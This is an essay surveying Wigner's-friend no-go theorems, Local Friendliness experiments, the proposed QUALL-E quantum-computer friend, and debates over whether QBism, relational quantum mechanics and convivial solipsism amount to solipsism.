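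With three choices of measurement on each side, results can violate a Bell inequality without violating the limits set by Local Friendliness. To demonstrate this, the experimenters mixed entangled pairs of photons with pairs that were correlated but not entangled, and varied the proportion. For each mixture they measured all nine combinations of choices, typically detecting about 91,000 pairs for each combination. When the entangled share was 0.80 or 0.81, the results violated a Bell inequality but satisfied all 932 constraints that follow from Local Friendliness. At 0.87 they also violated one of those constraints.

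The experimenters call this a proof of principle, because few people would accept a photon's path as an observer. The path and the thing it supposedly observes are both properties of one photon. Anyone who thinks every physical system is an observer should take the result as evidence against Local Friendliness, but others can say that nobody in the experiment saw anything until the detectors clicked. The experiment also left the usual loopholes open. For example, the two sides were not far enough apart to exclude a signal between them, and the experimenters did not choose the settings separately for each pair of photons.

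### Six assumptions, four of them metaphysical

The theorem of 2019 does not specify who or what counts as an observer. Wiseman and colleagues replaced Absoluteness of Observed Events with assumptions about thoughts, so that critics could not simply declare a particular friend ineligible. They prove that these six assumptions cannot all be true:

1. Local Agency: a random choice in an experiment is uncorrelated with any relevant event that light leaving the choice could not reach. This combines No-Superdeterminism with Locality.
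2. Physical Supervenience: every thought depends on physical events in a brain or other processor, and so has a location in space and time.
3. Ego Absolutism: "My communicable thoughts are absolutely real."
4. Friendliness: if a system independently displays cognitive ability at least equal to mine, it thinks at least as well as I do, and any thought it communicates is "as real as any communicable thought of my own".
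5. Human-Level Artificial Intelligence: a digital computer can run a program that thinks as well as a human being.
6. Universal Quantum Computing: very large and very fast quantum computers are possible.

Suppose that Charlie talks and reasons as well as I do, looks at his particle, and sends Alice a message about what he saw. Friendliness implies that the thought he reports is as real as mine. My thoughts are absolutely real by Ego Absolutism, so his is too, and c has a single value. Physical Supervenience places that thought in Charlie's brain or processor, where no signal from Alice's or Bob's choice can reach it. Local Agency then gives the limit of 2 on S, by the same steps as before. The two technological assumptions imply that somebody could build a Charlie for whom S exceeds 2.

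### From my thoughts to Charlie's

Wiseman wrote the passage on Ego Absolutism in the first person and asks readers to take "my" as referring to themselves. The passage cites Descartes, and Wigner's remark about the cogito, for the view that I am more certain of my own thoughts than of anything else. So if anything is absolutely real, my thoughts are the natural place to start. A thought can be real in this sense even if it is false.

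The cogito does not prove Ego Absolutism, and Wiseman and colleagues agree that the assumption may be false. "Absolutely" means that my thought exists without qualification, not only in this world or only for me. I can be certain that I am thinking "up" without knowing whether a copy of me in another branch of the universe is thinking "down". Descartes' argument would make the copy just as certain of its own thought.

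Friendliness is the theorem's premise that other minds' thoughts are as real as mine, which the cogito does not establish. The argument for it resembles Turing's. When we exchange messages with a stranger, we soon treat the stranger's thoughts as no less real than ours, without seeing their face or examining their brain. Wiseman and colleagues ask what would justify treating an artificial intelligence differently if it conversed as well. They do not require any particular processing inside the system, because nobody agrees on which processing amounts to thought, and nobody could inspect a quantum computer in a superposition without disturbing it.

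A metaphysical solipsist has to reject Friendliness and can then accept the other five assumptions. An epistemological solipsist may find Friendliness reasonable but will deny knowing that it is true. Someone can also reject Friendliness without being a solipsist, because it covers everything that displays enough ability. A single machine that talked as well as I do but had no thoughts would make it false, even if every human being had a mind. Block's program, which looks up all its replies in a list, may be such a machine, though one could argue that its ability is not "independent" because its designers supplied every reply.

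Friendliness also concerns thoughts, not experiences. Wiseman and colleagues avoid the word "consciousness" because they expect people to disagree about what it is and whether a machine could have it. If zombies can have beliefs and report them, a zombie could play Charlie without affecting the proof. Friendliness therefore excludes the faux-folk, who have no thoughts, but not such zombies.

### Which assumption each approach gives up

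Wiseman and colleagues match each assumption with an approach to quantum theory that rejects it.

| Approach | Assumption it rejects | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-variable theories, such as pilot-wave theory | Local Agency | A choice made here can affect particles far away at once |
| Single-mind version of many worlds | Physical Supervenience | Minds are not part of the physical world |
| Many worlds, relational quantum mechanics, QBism | Ego Absolutism | A thought is real relative to a world, a system or an agent |
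| Spontaneous collapse | Friendliness | A quantum computer could talk like a person without having definite thoughts |
| Penrose's theory | Human-Level Artificial Intelligence | Human intelligence depends on a process that no program can carry out |
| Thinking causes collapse | Universal Quantum Computing | A computer that thought could not stay in the required superpositions |

The entry for spontaneous collapse may look surprising, since these theories give a human friend a definite result almost at once. But a quantum computer constantly corrects its own errors. It would treat each rare collapse as an error and repair it, so a program running on it could remain in a superposition of two trains of thought, with nothing in the physical state to single out either one. Defenders of these theories have to conclude that, however well the program talks, its thoughts are not real in the way their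 own are.

The British physicist Roger Penrose holds that human intelligence arises from a gravity-related collapse of the quantum state, which no computer can simulate. In his view, a computer following an algorithm cannot grasp mathematical truth as people do. By late 2026, AI programs had proved theorems that mathematicians had sought for decades, which makes his view harder to defend. Penrose could reply that finding a proof is different from understanding it, but whether Friendliness applies to a system depends only on the ability it displays.

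The table omits the popular view that quantum theory needs no interpretation, which Fuchs and Peres defended in an article that predates QBism. Wiseman and colleagues argue that the theorem rules this view out, because people who hold it reject none of the six assumptions, which cannot all be true.

### An artificial friend

A human Charlie would be almost impossible to reverse, so Wiseman and colleagues propose using QUALL-E, a program on a quantum computer, instead. People would first talk with it until they were satisfied that it thinks as well as they do. During these conversations it would run much as it would on an ordinary computer, without large superpositions.

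In the experiment, QUALL-E receives a quantum bit, or qubit, entangled with one of Bob's. It thinks about whether the value is 0 or 1 and sends Alice a message. If Alice chooses to ask, she reads the message. If she chooses to reverse, she returns it unread, has the computer run all its steps backwards, and then measures a different observable on the qubit. The reversal need not be perfect, since the photon experiment broke one of the limits even with about 20 per cent noise.

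If QUALL-E needs about a second to look, think and reply, Bob must be roughly a light-second away, almost as far as the Moon. Bob and Alice must also both be thinkers, because the theorem's assumptions guarantee an absolute result only when somebody has thought about it, so a detector click alone is not enough.

An experiment on something that may have a mind needs its consent. QUALL-E might object to losing a second of its life, or fear that the reversal would destroy it and create a replacement. Wiseman and colleagues suggest letting it withdraw from any run. They would also repeat the experiment with several such programs, in case one was dishonest about its thoughts. They see no point in asking for a note like Deutsch's, because to leave the same marks whatever it saw, QUALL-E would have to do the equivalent of pressing a button that always prints the same sentence.

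They estimate the computer's size by assuming that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ arithmetical operations per second. Each operation takes about 10,000 elementary logical steps, and a reversible computer has to keep enough information to undo every step, so they arrive at about 10¹⁹ logical qubits. Each logical qubit consists of around a thousand physical ones to protect it from errors. The computation would take about 10¹⁴ successive steps of 189 millionths of a second each, so one second of human thought would take QUALL-E almost 600 years.

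Wiseman and colleagues think that faster hardware, better error correction and programs designed for the purpose could together make up the missing factor of ten billion, perhaps within decades. The number of operations needed is also uncertain. They calculate that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, needed only about 10¹² operations per second to write at human speed. By their formula, that would reduce the time from 600 years to about five months.

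AI has since advanced much faster than quantum computing. The assumption about AI was still speculative in 2023, but in late 2026, AI models hold long conversations on almost any subject and often complete work that would take a skilled person a day or more. No quantum computer is anywhere near the required size.

### Small friends on real quantum computers

Zeng and colleagues have begun to fill the gap between a photon and QUALL-E. To measure how far a friend resembles an observer, they considered mass, complexity and consciousness, among other properties, and chose the "branch factor". This is the number of computing steps needed to make the friend's state after seeing 0 interfere with its state after seeing 1, minus the number needed to tell the two states apart. With a human friend, telling the states apart is easy, but making them interfere, as a superobserver would have to do, is enormously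 hard.

Their friend was a row of n qubits that all become 0 or all become 1 when the friend "looks". Changing one state into the other takes n steps by their count, and telling them apart takes one, so the branch factor is n − 1. In 2024, they exceeded the limit of 2 with a branch factor of 4 on IBM's Torino machine and 16 on Quantinuum's 20-qubit H1-1. Two other IBM machines exceeded it only at a branch factor of zero. As in the photon experiment, the two sides were not far apart.

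I doubt this brings the friend much closer to being an observer. A row of 17 qubits with the same value contains one bit of information in 17 copies, and copying information does not turn it into a thought. The measure does capture why people are hard to put into superpositions, but that difficulty is not specific to observers, since it also applies to bricks.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that if violations stopped above a certain branch factor, this could be evidence that larger friends count as observers and that quantum states collapse when they look. But experimenters would first have to rule out noise, which could produce the same pattern. In the team's simulations, an error rate of 2 per cent per step ended the violations above a branch factor of 9, even though the simulated machine obeyed quantum mechanics throughout.

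### How many Charlies?

Kent objects that the six assumptions do not yet contradict one another, because the number of friends may change during the experiment. After Parfit's machine copies Bob, there may be two people who both remember being Bob. They live in the same world, and each can truthfully say that his thoughts are absolutely real. Something similar may happen in the laboratory, with one Charlie before he looks, two after he looks (one who saw up and one who saw down), and one again after Alice asks him what he saw or reverses his measurement.

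The proof then fails at its first step, which sorts the runs by the value of c, because with two Charlies every run has two values. Unlike in the many-worlds interpretation, Alice never splits. Kent thinks the textbook rules even suggest such a picture. From outside, the state of the laboratory has two components after Charlie looks, and one again once Alice has finished her measurement.

One can repair the theorem by also assuming that exactly one Charlie exists throughout. The premise about other minds is then stronger than it first appeared, because the proof needs exactly one thinker in the laboratory, whereas at least one would be enough to refute a solipsist.

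In *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, Jones and Müller (2024) point to a similar ambiguity in the word "my". If people reproduced by splitting in two, "my thoughts" would have no clear meaning for someone about to split. Copying a program on an ordinary computer raises the same difficulty without quantum mechanics, and is far easier than building QUALL-E. Jones and Müller conclude that the difficulty of describing everyone's observations together is not unique to quantum theory. They accept, however, that classical copying cannot exceed the Local Friendliness limits, which requires quantum mechanics.

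### Thoughts or conscious thoughts

Kent also argues that the reasons for the assumptions support them only if "thought" means "conscious thought". The appeal to Descartes relies on my being certain of my thoughts because I am aware of them. If my brain solved a crossword clue overnight without my noticing, I would have no special certainty about it. Ego Absolutism is therefore most plausible for conscious thoughts. But Friendliness gives the same standing to the thoughts of any system that displays enough ability, whether or not it is aware of anything.

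Adding "conscious" to both assumptions makes them fit together better but makes Friendliness harder to accept. Friendliness would then imply that anything that talks and reasons as well as I do is conscious, which people who take zombies or the gaming problem seriously will question. Wiseman and colleagues left consciousness out to avoid this dispute. Their version assumes less about other minds, but it loses some of the support that Descartes seemed to offer.

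### Okon's doubts

Okon (2022), in *Reassessing the strength of a class of Wigner's friend no-go theorems*, criticises the theorem of 2019 and an earlier one by Brukner. One complaint is that Absoluteness of Observed Events, as Bong and colleagues formulate it mathematically, combines two claims. It requires that every observer gets a single, objective result, and that Alice's result matches Charlie's whenever she asks him. The second requirement is not trivial, because Charlie's laboratory is perfectly isolated and asking him is a measurement on the whole of it. It seems trivial because we imagine Alice opening a door. She could even "ask" by undoing his measurement and repeating it, and then a different result would be no surprise.

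According to Okon, pilot-wave theory gives both a friend and the superobserver who asks for the friend's result objective results, but the two need not agree. Whether they agree can depend on what someone does at the other end of the experiment. Bong and colleagues instead classify the theory as violating Locality.

Okon uses the distinction to deny that the theorem's assumptions are weaker than Bell's, since Bell's experiment has no friends whose results need to match anything. Okon describes a toy model in which results are random and unrelated when people measure particles directly, but show quantum correlations when superobservers measure whole laboratories. The model stays within Bell's limit in an ordinary Bell experiment but exceeds the Local Friendliness limit. Real particles exceed Bell's limit, so the model cannot describe our world, but the logical point does not require it to.

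Wiseman and colleagues argue that Bell experiments also depend on reliable reports, because physicists have to trust that a computer's records match the original results. Okon anticipates this reply and answers that separate copying mistakes at each end could not create quantum correlations that the original results lacked. I think Okon is right, but it is still hard to give up the assumption that the answer Alice receives matches Charlie's thought. Without it, Charlie could think "up" and report this honestly through working equipment, and Alice could still receive the answer "down". Testimony from someone in a sealed laboratory would no longer be a guide to what that person had seen.

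Okon also finds a mistake about matching results in another argument, which Daniela Frauchiger and Renato Renner published in 2018. Two friends and two superobservers each make a fixed measurement, and each reasons about what the others must have found. Jones and Müller explain that the four can contradict one another when they pool their predictions, even if they use only predictions with probability 0 or 1. In one run in twelve, on average, the superobservers get a pair of results that the combined reasoning rules out. The argument assumes that if I am certain that you are certain of something, and we both reasoned from the same theory, then I can be certain of it too. Okon objects that the argument relies on correlations between the friends' and superobservers' results that quantum mechanics does not guarantee. The Local Friendliness limit avoids this particular problem because it concerns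 only results that Alice and Bob still have at the end.

Okon also doubts whether quantum mechanics predicts 2√2. Because of the measurement problem, the standard theory does not specify what happens to the laboratory when Charlie looks. Pilot-wave theory predicts a sum above 2, but spontaneous collapse theories do not. Okon argues that stipulating that Charlie evolves unitarily does not settle the prediction. If Charlie also gets a single objective result, the quantum state must leave something out, and whatever it leaves out could change the predictions.

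The theorem about thoughts addresses this by assuming that large quantum computers are possible, since a quantum computer by definition gives the results that quantum theory predicts. Anyone who doubts the prediction for QUALL-E can reject that assumption. Okon adds that an experiment nobody can perform has little force. No measurement yet rules out the four metaphysical assumptions, but people who hold all four already have to predict that either no computer program will ever think as well as they do, or nobody will be able to run such a program on a quantum computer and reverse it.

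## Interpretations of quantum mechanics accused of solipsism

QBists, defenders of relational quantum mechanics and the French researcher Hervé Zwirn, who calls his view "convivial solipsism", all deny that anyone's results or thoughts are absolute, including their own. This is how they avoid the theorems about Wigner's friend. If I see a flash, that is a fact for me, but it need not be one for anybody else. Critics object that this shuts each of us in a private world, and some call it solipsism.

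### Three results that ought to agree

Adlam (2022), in *Does Science need Intersubjectivity?*, gives the charge a precise form. Applied to Wigner and his friend, it concerns three results:

- *f* is what the friend experiences when she looks for the flash.
- *e* is what Wigner finds if he then measures the electron's vertical spin himself.
- *r* is what Wigner hears if he asks the friend what she saw.

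In the state Φ, "flash" occurs only with spin up and "no flash" only with spin down. So if Wigner finds spin up, he is certain to hear "yes", and *e*, the spin he finds, always equals *r*, the reply he hears. We would normally expect *r* to equal *f*, what the friend saw, because we expect our friends' reports to match what they saw. Other writers call this assumption Tracking. It does not follow from the linear equations, which never select a single *f*. A collapse would guarantee it by settling the result for everybody at once, and in the many-worlds interpretation it holds within each branch. The accused views have neither collapses nor equally real branches.

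Suppose the friend saw a flash but Wigner finds spin down. When he asks whether she saw one, he must hear "no", although in her own experience she answers "yes". They experience different answers in the same conversation, and neither can ever notice. Pienaar calls this a picture of "island universes".

Relational quantum mechanics is not metaphysical solipsism, since other observers exist, even if each is isolated from the rest. *Relational Quantum Mechanics is about Facts, not States* (2021) calls the theory "the antithesis of solipsism" because it describes a network of interactions between equals. The theory is not quite epistemological solipsism either, since I may know that my friend has experiences without knowing which ones.

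But I doubt that the two questions are so separate. Most arguments for other minds start from what people say and do. If nothing connects the words I hear from my friend with her experience, those words are poor evidence that she has any. A physicist who gives up shared facts can still assume that other observers exist, but has a weaker case for inferring it.

### QBism and the friend's report

*QBism, Polishing Some Points* (Fuchs and Stacey, 2025) highlights three tenets of QBism. The Born rule is advice about how an agent should make decisions, not a law of nature. All probabilities, even those equal to 1, are personal beliefs that "never tell nature what to do". The result of a measurement is itself an experience of the agent who was betting on it.

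Under the second tenet, QBists cannot guarantee even that *e* will equal *r*. If Wigner assigns the state Φ, he should be certain that the friend's answer will match the electron, but he could still be wrong. Adlam notes that this does not help against the charge of solipsism, because nothing guarantees that *r* will equal *f* either.

Some QBists have answered that people can build a common world by talking, because when my friend puts her experience into words, those words enter my experience. Adlam replies with a dilemma. If listening to someone is a measurement like any other, then the words I hear are my own result and may not be the words my friend thinks she is saying. If conversation is an exception, so that people can disagree about instruments but never about what somebody said, then colleagues who look at the same dial should often tell each other different readings, which does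 not regularly happen.

*The Quantum Agreement Theorem* (2025) mentions QBist work on how observers can bring agreement about. If Alice measures a system before Bob does, she can predict with probability 1 what he will observe. But for a QBist this probability is Alice's belief about Bob, and she can check it only against what she hears from him. The paper starts from a classical theorem that Robert Aumann published in 1976. Suppose two people begin with the same probabilities, and each is certain what probability the other now gives to some event, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. Then their probabilities for the event must be equal. The theorem cannot show how observers isolated in their own experience could come to agree, because it assumes that each already knows what the other believes.

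Another reply is to redefine "objective". According to *What is Physics For?* (2026), objectivity in QBism is invariance across a community of agents, and does not require access to a world independent of agency. But I would still have to find out whether something is invariant across agents, and I have only my own experience to go on.

I think QBists do better to say that quantum theory was never supposed to show that my friends' testimony is reliable. A manual for placing bets need not do that, and I may have other reasons for relying on testimony. Adlam does not object to QBism in this modest form, as a guide to prediction until somebody discovers what underlies the predictions, but does object to the further claim that nothing underlies them, or nothing that anyone could ever describe.

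### Relational quantum mechanics and the sunrise

Relational quantum mechanics treats every physical system as a possible observer, so it allows for many observers other than oneself. In *Can Alice do science and have friends, in a relational quantum world?*, Rovelli (2024) gives three replies to the charge of solipsism.

Reports are informative because if Alice hears Bob say he measured a certain value, she can expect to find the same value herself. This is the agreement between *r* and *e*, which are both facts relative to Alice.

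Rovelli also argues that laws are not relative. Whether an electron has spin up is relative to a system, but the probability of finding spin up in one direction, given spin up in another, is the same for everyone. So Alice can discover a regularity and tell Bob about it, and she has no reason to doubt the regularities he reports to her. Zwirn objects that Alice hears Bob's announcement of a regularity as she hears any other remark, so it is just as relative to her as his report of a single result.

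Finally, human scientists are large bodies that share an environment, and decoherence makes their records stable. This explains why Alice can reason as if Bob's result were definite all along. But this explanation concerns Bob's result relative to Alice, and Adlam and Rovelli themselves pointed out in an earlier joint paper that that relative result seems to have no connection with the result Bob experienced.

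Rovelli's deeper answer is that the critics ask for too much. When Copernicus taught us that the sun does not move, we kept the idea of a sunrise and learned what a sunrise really is. In the same way, telling each other our results is whatever scientists have been doing all along, and it has worked. Rovelli knows of no way to test whether Alice "really" saw the same value as Bob, and he calls the question meaningless, like asking whether two distant events are "really" simultaneous.

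The comparison with simultaneity seems to me to fail. Nobody experiences absolute simultaneity, so we lose nothing when we drop it, but according to Rovelli, Bob and Alice each experienced a result. Rovelli's test for meaning is also close to the one that led the young Ayer to treat claims about other people's sensations as claims about their behaviour. I cannot test by observation whether anyone else has experiences. If that made the question meaningless, Rovelli could not state the assumption on which he says the theory rests, that other systems have experiences as I do.

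### Adding a link between perspectives

Before writing this defence, Rovelli tried to answer the charge by changing the theory. *Information is Physical* (Adlam and Rovelli, 2022) adds a postulate of "cross-perspective links". If Alice has measured something, and nothing has since destroyed the record of it in her body, anyone who measures that record will get the result she got. For Wigner and his friend, this means that *r* equals *f*. Since *e* equals *r* anyway, all three are equal.

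The condition about destroying the record matters little in everyday life, because erasing what a person has seen would require a superobserver's control over her body. It matters a great deal when a single particle serves as the observer, since physicists can easily measure the particle in a way that destroys its record.

The drawback is that, although quantum states remain relative, the friend's seeing a flash is now an absolute fact. Adlam and Rovelli therefore have to explain why the joint test still gives +1 every time, when most people take interference as a sign that neither result has happened to the exclusion of the other. They answer that what happens when two systems interact depends on their history with each other. Wigner has not yet interacted with anything that carries the friend's result, so Φ correctly describes his relation to the laboratory. The joint test then destroys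 the record of what she saw, but does not show that she saw nothing in particular.

In 2024 Rovelli distinguished the absolute link from a weaker one, which he now prefers. The weaker link only defines what an observer means, within their own perspective, by saying that a friend saw a flash. The observer can use it without contradiction, but it does not answer the charge of solipsism, because the agreement it describes holds only relative to that observer.

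The absolute link may also be incompatible with the usual motive for relative facts. In *Is Quantum Relativism Untameable?*, Riedel calls a relative-fact view "tame" if it accepts that there is an absolute fact about what each observer's result is relative to that observer, and that observers can communicate these results to one another. He calls all other relative-fact views "feral". Riedel argues that tame views are ruled out by a "revenge" version of the theorem they were meant to escape.

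In the original proof, *c* was what Charlie saw in the sealed laboratory. The proof can be repeated with *c* as what Charlie saw *relative to Charlie*. If there is an absolute fact about this, *c* still has a single value in each run. If Charlie can communicate it, Alice's result still equals *c* whenever she asks him. The remaining steps concern only locality and free choice, so the sum S still cannot exceed 2, whereas quantum mechanics predicts 2.83.

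Someone who wants the absolute link can give up locality, and Rovelli accepts that absolute facts of this kind would clash badly with common-sense ideas about space and time. But a physicist willing to give up locality could have kept ordinary absolute results from the start. If Riedel is right, relative facts help with the theorem only when we give up either communication or any final fact about what our friends have seen.

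*Beyond relationalism in quantum theory* (Pipa, 2023) avoids results that are private to one observer by proposing that, when the friend's laboratory is perfectly sealed, there is no definite result for anyone, including the friend. However, this resembles the "suspended animation" that Wigner could not accept.

### Convivial solipsism

Zwirn openly takes the feral side, with a view he developed in 2000 from a remark by d'Espagnat. He holds that the quantum state never collapses and that a measurement happens when an observer's perception selects one term of the superposition, at random and with the probabilities of the Born rule. He does not consider this a physical process. The observer's perceptions then stay "hung on" to that term, so later observations fit earlier ones.

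Asking a friend what she saw is also a measurement, so if our records are intact, I can never hear her contradict what I saw. This agreement is the "convivial" part of convivial solipsism. But her perception selected its own result at random, and no rule coordinates that selection with mine. What she saw (*f*) may therefore differ from what I saw (*e*), and since the report I hear from her (*r*) always matches *e*, it may also differ from *f*. In *Non-Absoluteness, Tracking, and Intersubjectivity in Perspectival Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*, Zwirn goes further and argues that I may hear all about Alice's measurement when, in her own history, she never made one. Each of us is like the single observer in Everett's solipsist alternative, except that there are many of us.

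Zwirn (2026), in *Reading Convivial Solipsism*, replies at length to the complaint that convivial solipsism denies other minds. According to the complaint, if Bob has a point of view of his own, his words express what he experiences, so a Bob whose words do not express this has no point of view. Zwirn answers that the critic has assumed Tracking in order to prove it. Bob can be fully conscious even if the report I hear is no guide to what he is conscious of. I lose only the right to infer from "Bob tells me he saw a flash", which holds from my point of view, that "Bob saw a flash" holds from his.

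In *The Measurement Problem* (2015), Zwirn says that no absolute standpoint exists from which to ask whether Bob might have seen "up" when Alice saw "down". The 2026 paper allows the question, but only in the language of a "Modeller", a theorist who compares what is true in different perspectives and who is not an observer. The Modeller may write "for the friend, a flash; for Wigner, no flash", but must always state whose perspective each result belongs to.

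A harder objection is to ask what makes the Bob I am talking to the same person as the Bob who has the experiences. Zwirn replies that they are the same person according to the theory, and that this does not imply having the same experiences under both descriptions. I find this too easy. We normally say that a voice on the telephone is Bob's because what he thinks and does affects what we hear. If the Bob who has the experiences might be having a different conversation, or none, calling both of them Bob does little to make them the same person.

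The status of other people also depends on which version of the view one accepts. On Zwirn's realist reading, other observers exist independently of me. On the minimal reading, observers and their surroundings are "structures articulated within experience", and the theory postulates nothing beyond that. The two readings make identical predictions. The minimal reading does not assert that only I exist, but it contains little that a metaphysical solipsist would reject.

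### A body with no mind attending

Albert and Loewer had earlier described a theory with a similar difficulty, though with absolute facts. In their single-mind theory the linear equations always hold, so the friend's brain ends up in a superposition of having seen a flash and having seen none. Her mind is not physical and follows one term or the other, with probabilities given by the Born rule. Which term it follows is an absolute fact.

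My mind also follows one term, possibly a different one. Suppose the weights are equal, my friend and I look at the same device, and our minds choose independently. There is then an even chance that our minds follow different terms. If mine follows "flash" and hers follows "no flash", I will still see her body beside me saying "I saw a flash", but her mind will be following the other term, where my body agrees with her that there was no flash. Physicists call such bodies "mindless hulks". After ten such observations, the chance that our minds still follow the same term is (½)¹⁰, or less than one in a thousand.

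A hulk is nearly a zombie, but the theory does not imply metaphysical solipsism. According to the theory, my friend's mind exists, but I am almost certainly not talking to her. One could add a rule that keeps minds on the same branch, but it would have to coordinate the minds of people who are far apart. This would bring back the action at a distance that many physicists hoped to avoid by giving up collapse.

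According to Zwirn, the mindless hulks led Albert and Loewer to their many-minds theory, in which every person has infinitely many minds. When the friend looks, each of her minds follows one term at random, so that a proportion |α|² of them see a flash and the rest see none. Wherever her body reports a flash, some of her minds saw one, so nobody talks to a hulk.

The repair has serious drawbacks. "My friend" now refers to infinitely many minds, and so does "I", although the cogito assures me only of the one mind that is doing this thinking. The physical state fixes what proportion of the minds see a flash, but not which ones do, so the state of the brain still doesn't determine what an individual mind experiences. The theory also includes other people's minds only by stipulating that every human brain is accompanied by minds, which gives a solipsist no reason to believe that they exist.

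### Whether anyone could confirm the theory

Adlam's main complaint is that physicists who give up shared facts also give up their evidence for quantum mechanics. Few of them have tested much of it themselves. They believe it because thousands of other people have reported results that fit. The argument goes like this:

1. If facts are not shared, the reports I hear tell me only about my own perspective.
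2. On relative-fact views, quantum mechanics is a theory about all perspectives.
3. One perspective is not enough to confirm a theory about all of them.
4. So if a relative-fact view is true, I have no good reason to believe quantum mechanics.
5. But quantum mechanics was my only reason for believing the relative-fact view.

Classical physicists could not inspect anyone else's experience either, but Adlam answers that they did not need to, because their theory was about planets and gases. My own experience can be evidence about a planet whether or not yours is similar, but it is much weaker evidence about a theory whose subject is everyone's experience.

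One could reject the third step by assuming that I am nothing special, so that the regularities I find hold for others too. Adlam compares this with the assumption that regularities persist through time, which we also cannot prove. But we have seen some regularities persist, and we can investigate which ones do and under what conditions, whereas nobody has ever compared two perspectives. The assumption that I am nothing special also does not specify how similar perspectives are. It would be true whether they were all identical or all random.

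This is the argument by analogy again, and it has the same weakness. I cannot infer from my own results how alike perspectives are, just as I could not infer from my own consciousness how alike human brains are. A philosopher who accepts Chalmers's preference for laws without arbitrary exceptions could apply it here too and expect the Born rule to hold for everyone. But Adlam doubts that relative-fact views leave room for this preference, because a regularity across perspectives would be a knowable, observer-independent fact, which these views deny. Rovelli, who counts laws as absolute, is better placed to answer this objection than someone who allows no such facts.

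Zwirn concedes most of the argument, including that each of us can confirm quantum mechanics only within a single perspective. In his view, science loses nothing as a result. The reports I read are data in my perspective, as are my instrument readings, and together they confirm quantum mechanics for me. An observer with a very unusual run of results might arrive at another theory, and I would never know. I can suppose that others find the same regularities, which Zwirn compares to assuming that other people are conscious.

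I think this concession brings Zwirn close to epistemological solipsism. He supposes that quantum mechanics holds for other people but does not claim to know it, much as an epistemological solipsist can suppose, without knowing, that other people have minds. He escapes the charge that his view defeats itself only by claiming to know less.

Adlam suspects that these interpretations don't let observers trust even their own memories. If a theory has no rule for when today's observer is the same as yesterday's, an observer's memories are reports from someone else's perspective, and can't be trusted any more than other people's reports. Russell had warned that a consistent solipsist must give up belief in the past as well as in other people. Zwirn can reply that he defines a perspective as one observer's whole sequence of experiences, and that the "hanging on" mechanism keeps the sequence consistent.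 But this reply builds in a link between one person's experiences over time, and Zwirn refuses to add that kind of link between two people.

### A conflict without any physics

The philosopher Christian List has argued that a similar conflict arises for consciousness in general. Four claims look plausible, and any three of them are consistent, but not all four:

- There are first-person facts, which no description from outside captures.
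- Other people have minds too, and so there are first-person facts for them as well.
- Reality is not fragmented: all the facts fit together.
- There is only one world.

Suppose that I have a toothache and you do not. "Christian has a toothache" and "Anita has none" are consistent, but both are descriptions from outside. If it is a further fact that *this* pain is present, then by the second claim it is equally a fact, from your perspective, that no pain is present. A single, unfragmented world cannot contain both facts.

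Someone who gives up first-person facts can keep the other three claims, and most scientists would probably choose this. Denying that other minds exist is metaphysical solipsism. Giving up the third claim leaves a reality made of pieces that do not fit together. List has explored giving up the fourth, so that each conscious subject has its own world, centred on that subject. These worlds can contain all the same physical events and differ only in whose experiences are present, whereas Everett's worlds contain different physical events.

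Relative-fact views make similar choices about results. The friend's "there was a flash" and Wigner's "there was none" cannot both be absolute facts about one world. Zwirn keeps both observers but does not combine what is true for one with what is true for the other, which resembles giving up either the third claim or the fourth. The single-mind theory keeps its facts absolute but places other people's minds where I cannot reach them.

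Saying whose fact it is can remove both contradictions, but the quantum one may come back. If I say "pain for me, none for you", List's contradiction disappears for anyone who thinks this description leaves nothing out, and you can still tell me truthfully how your tooth feels. Saying "a flash for the friend, none for Wigner" removes the quantum contradiction too. But if Riedel is right, it comes back once we add that these are absolute facts about the two of them and that they can tell each other what they saw, unless we give up locality or another of the theorem's assumptions.
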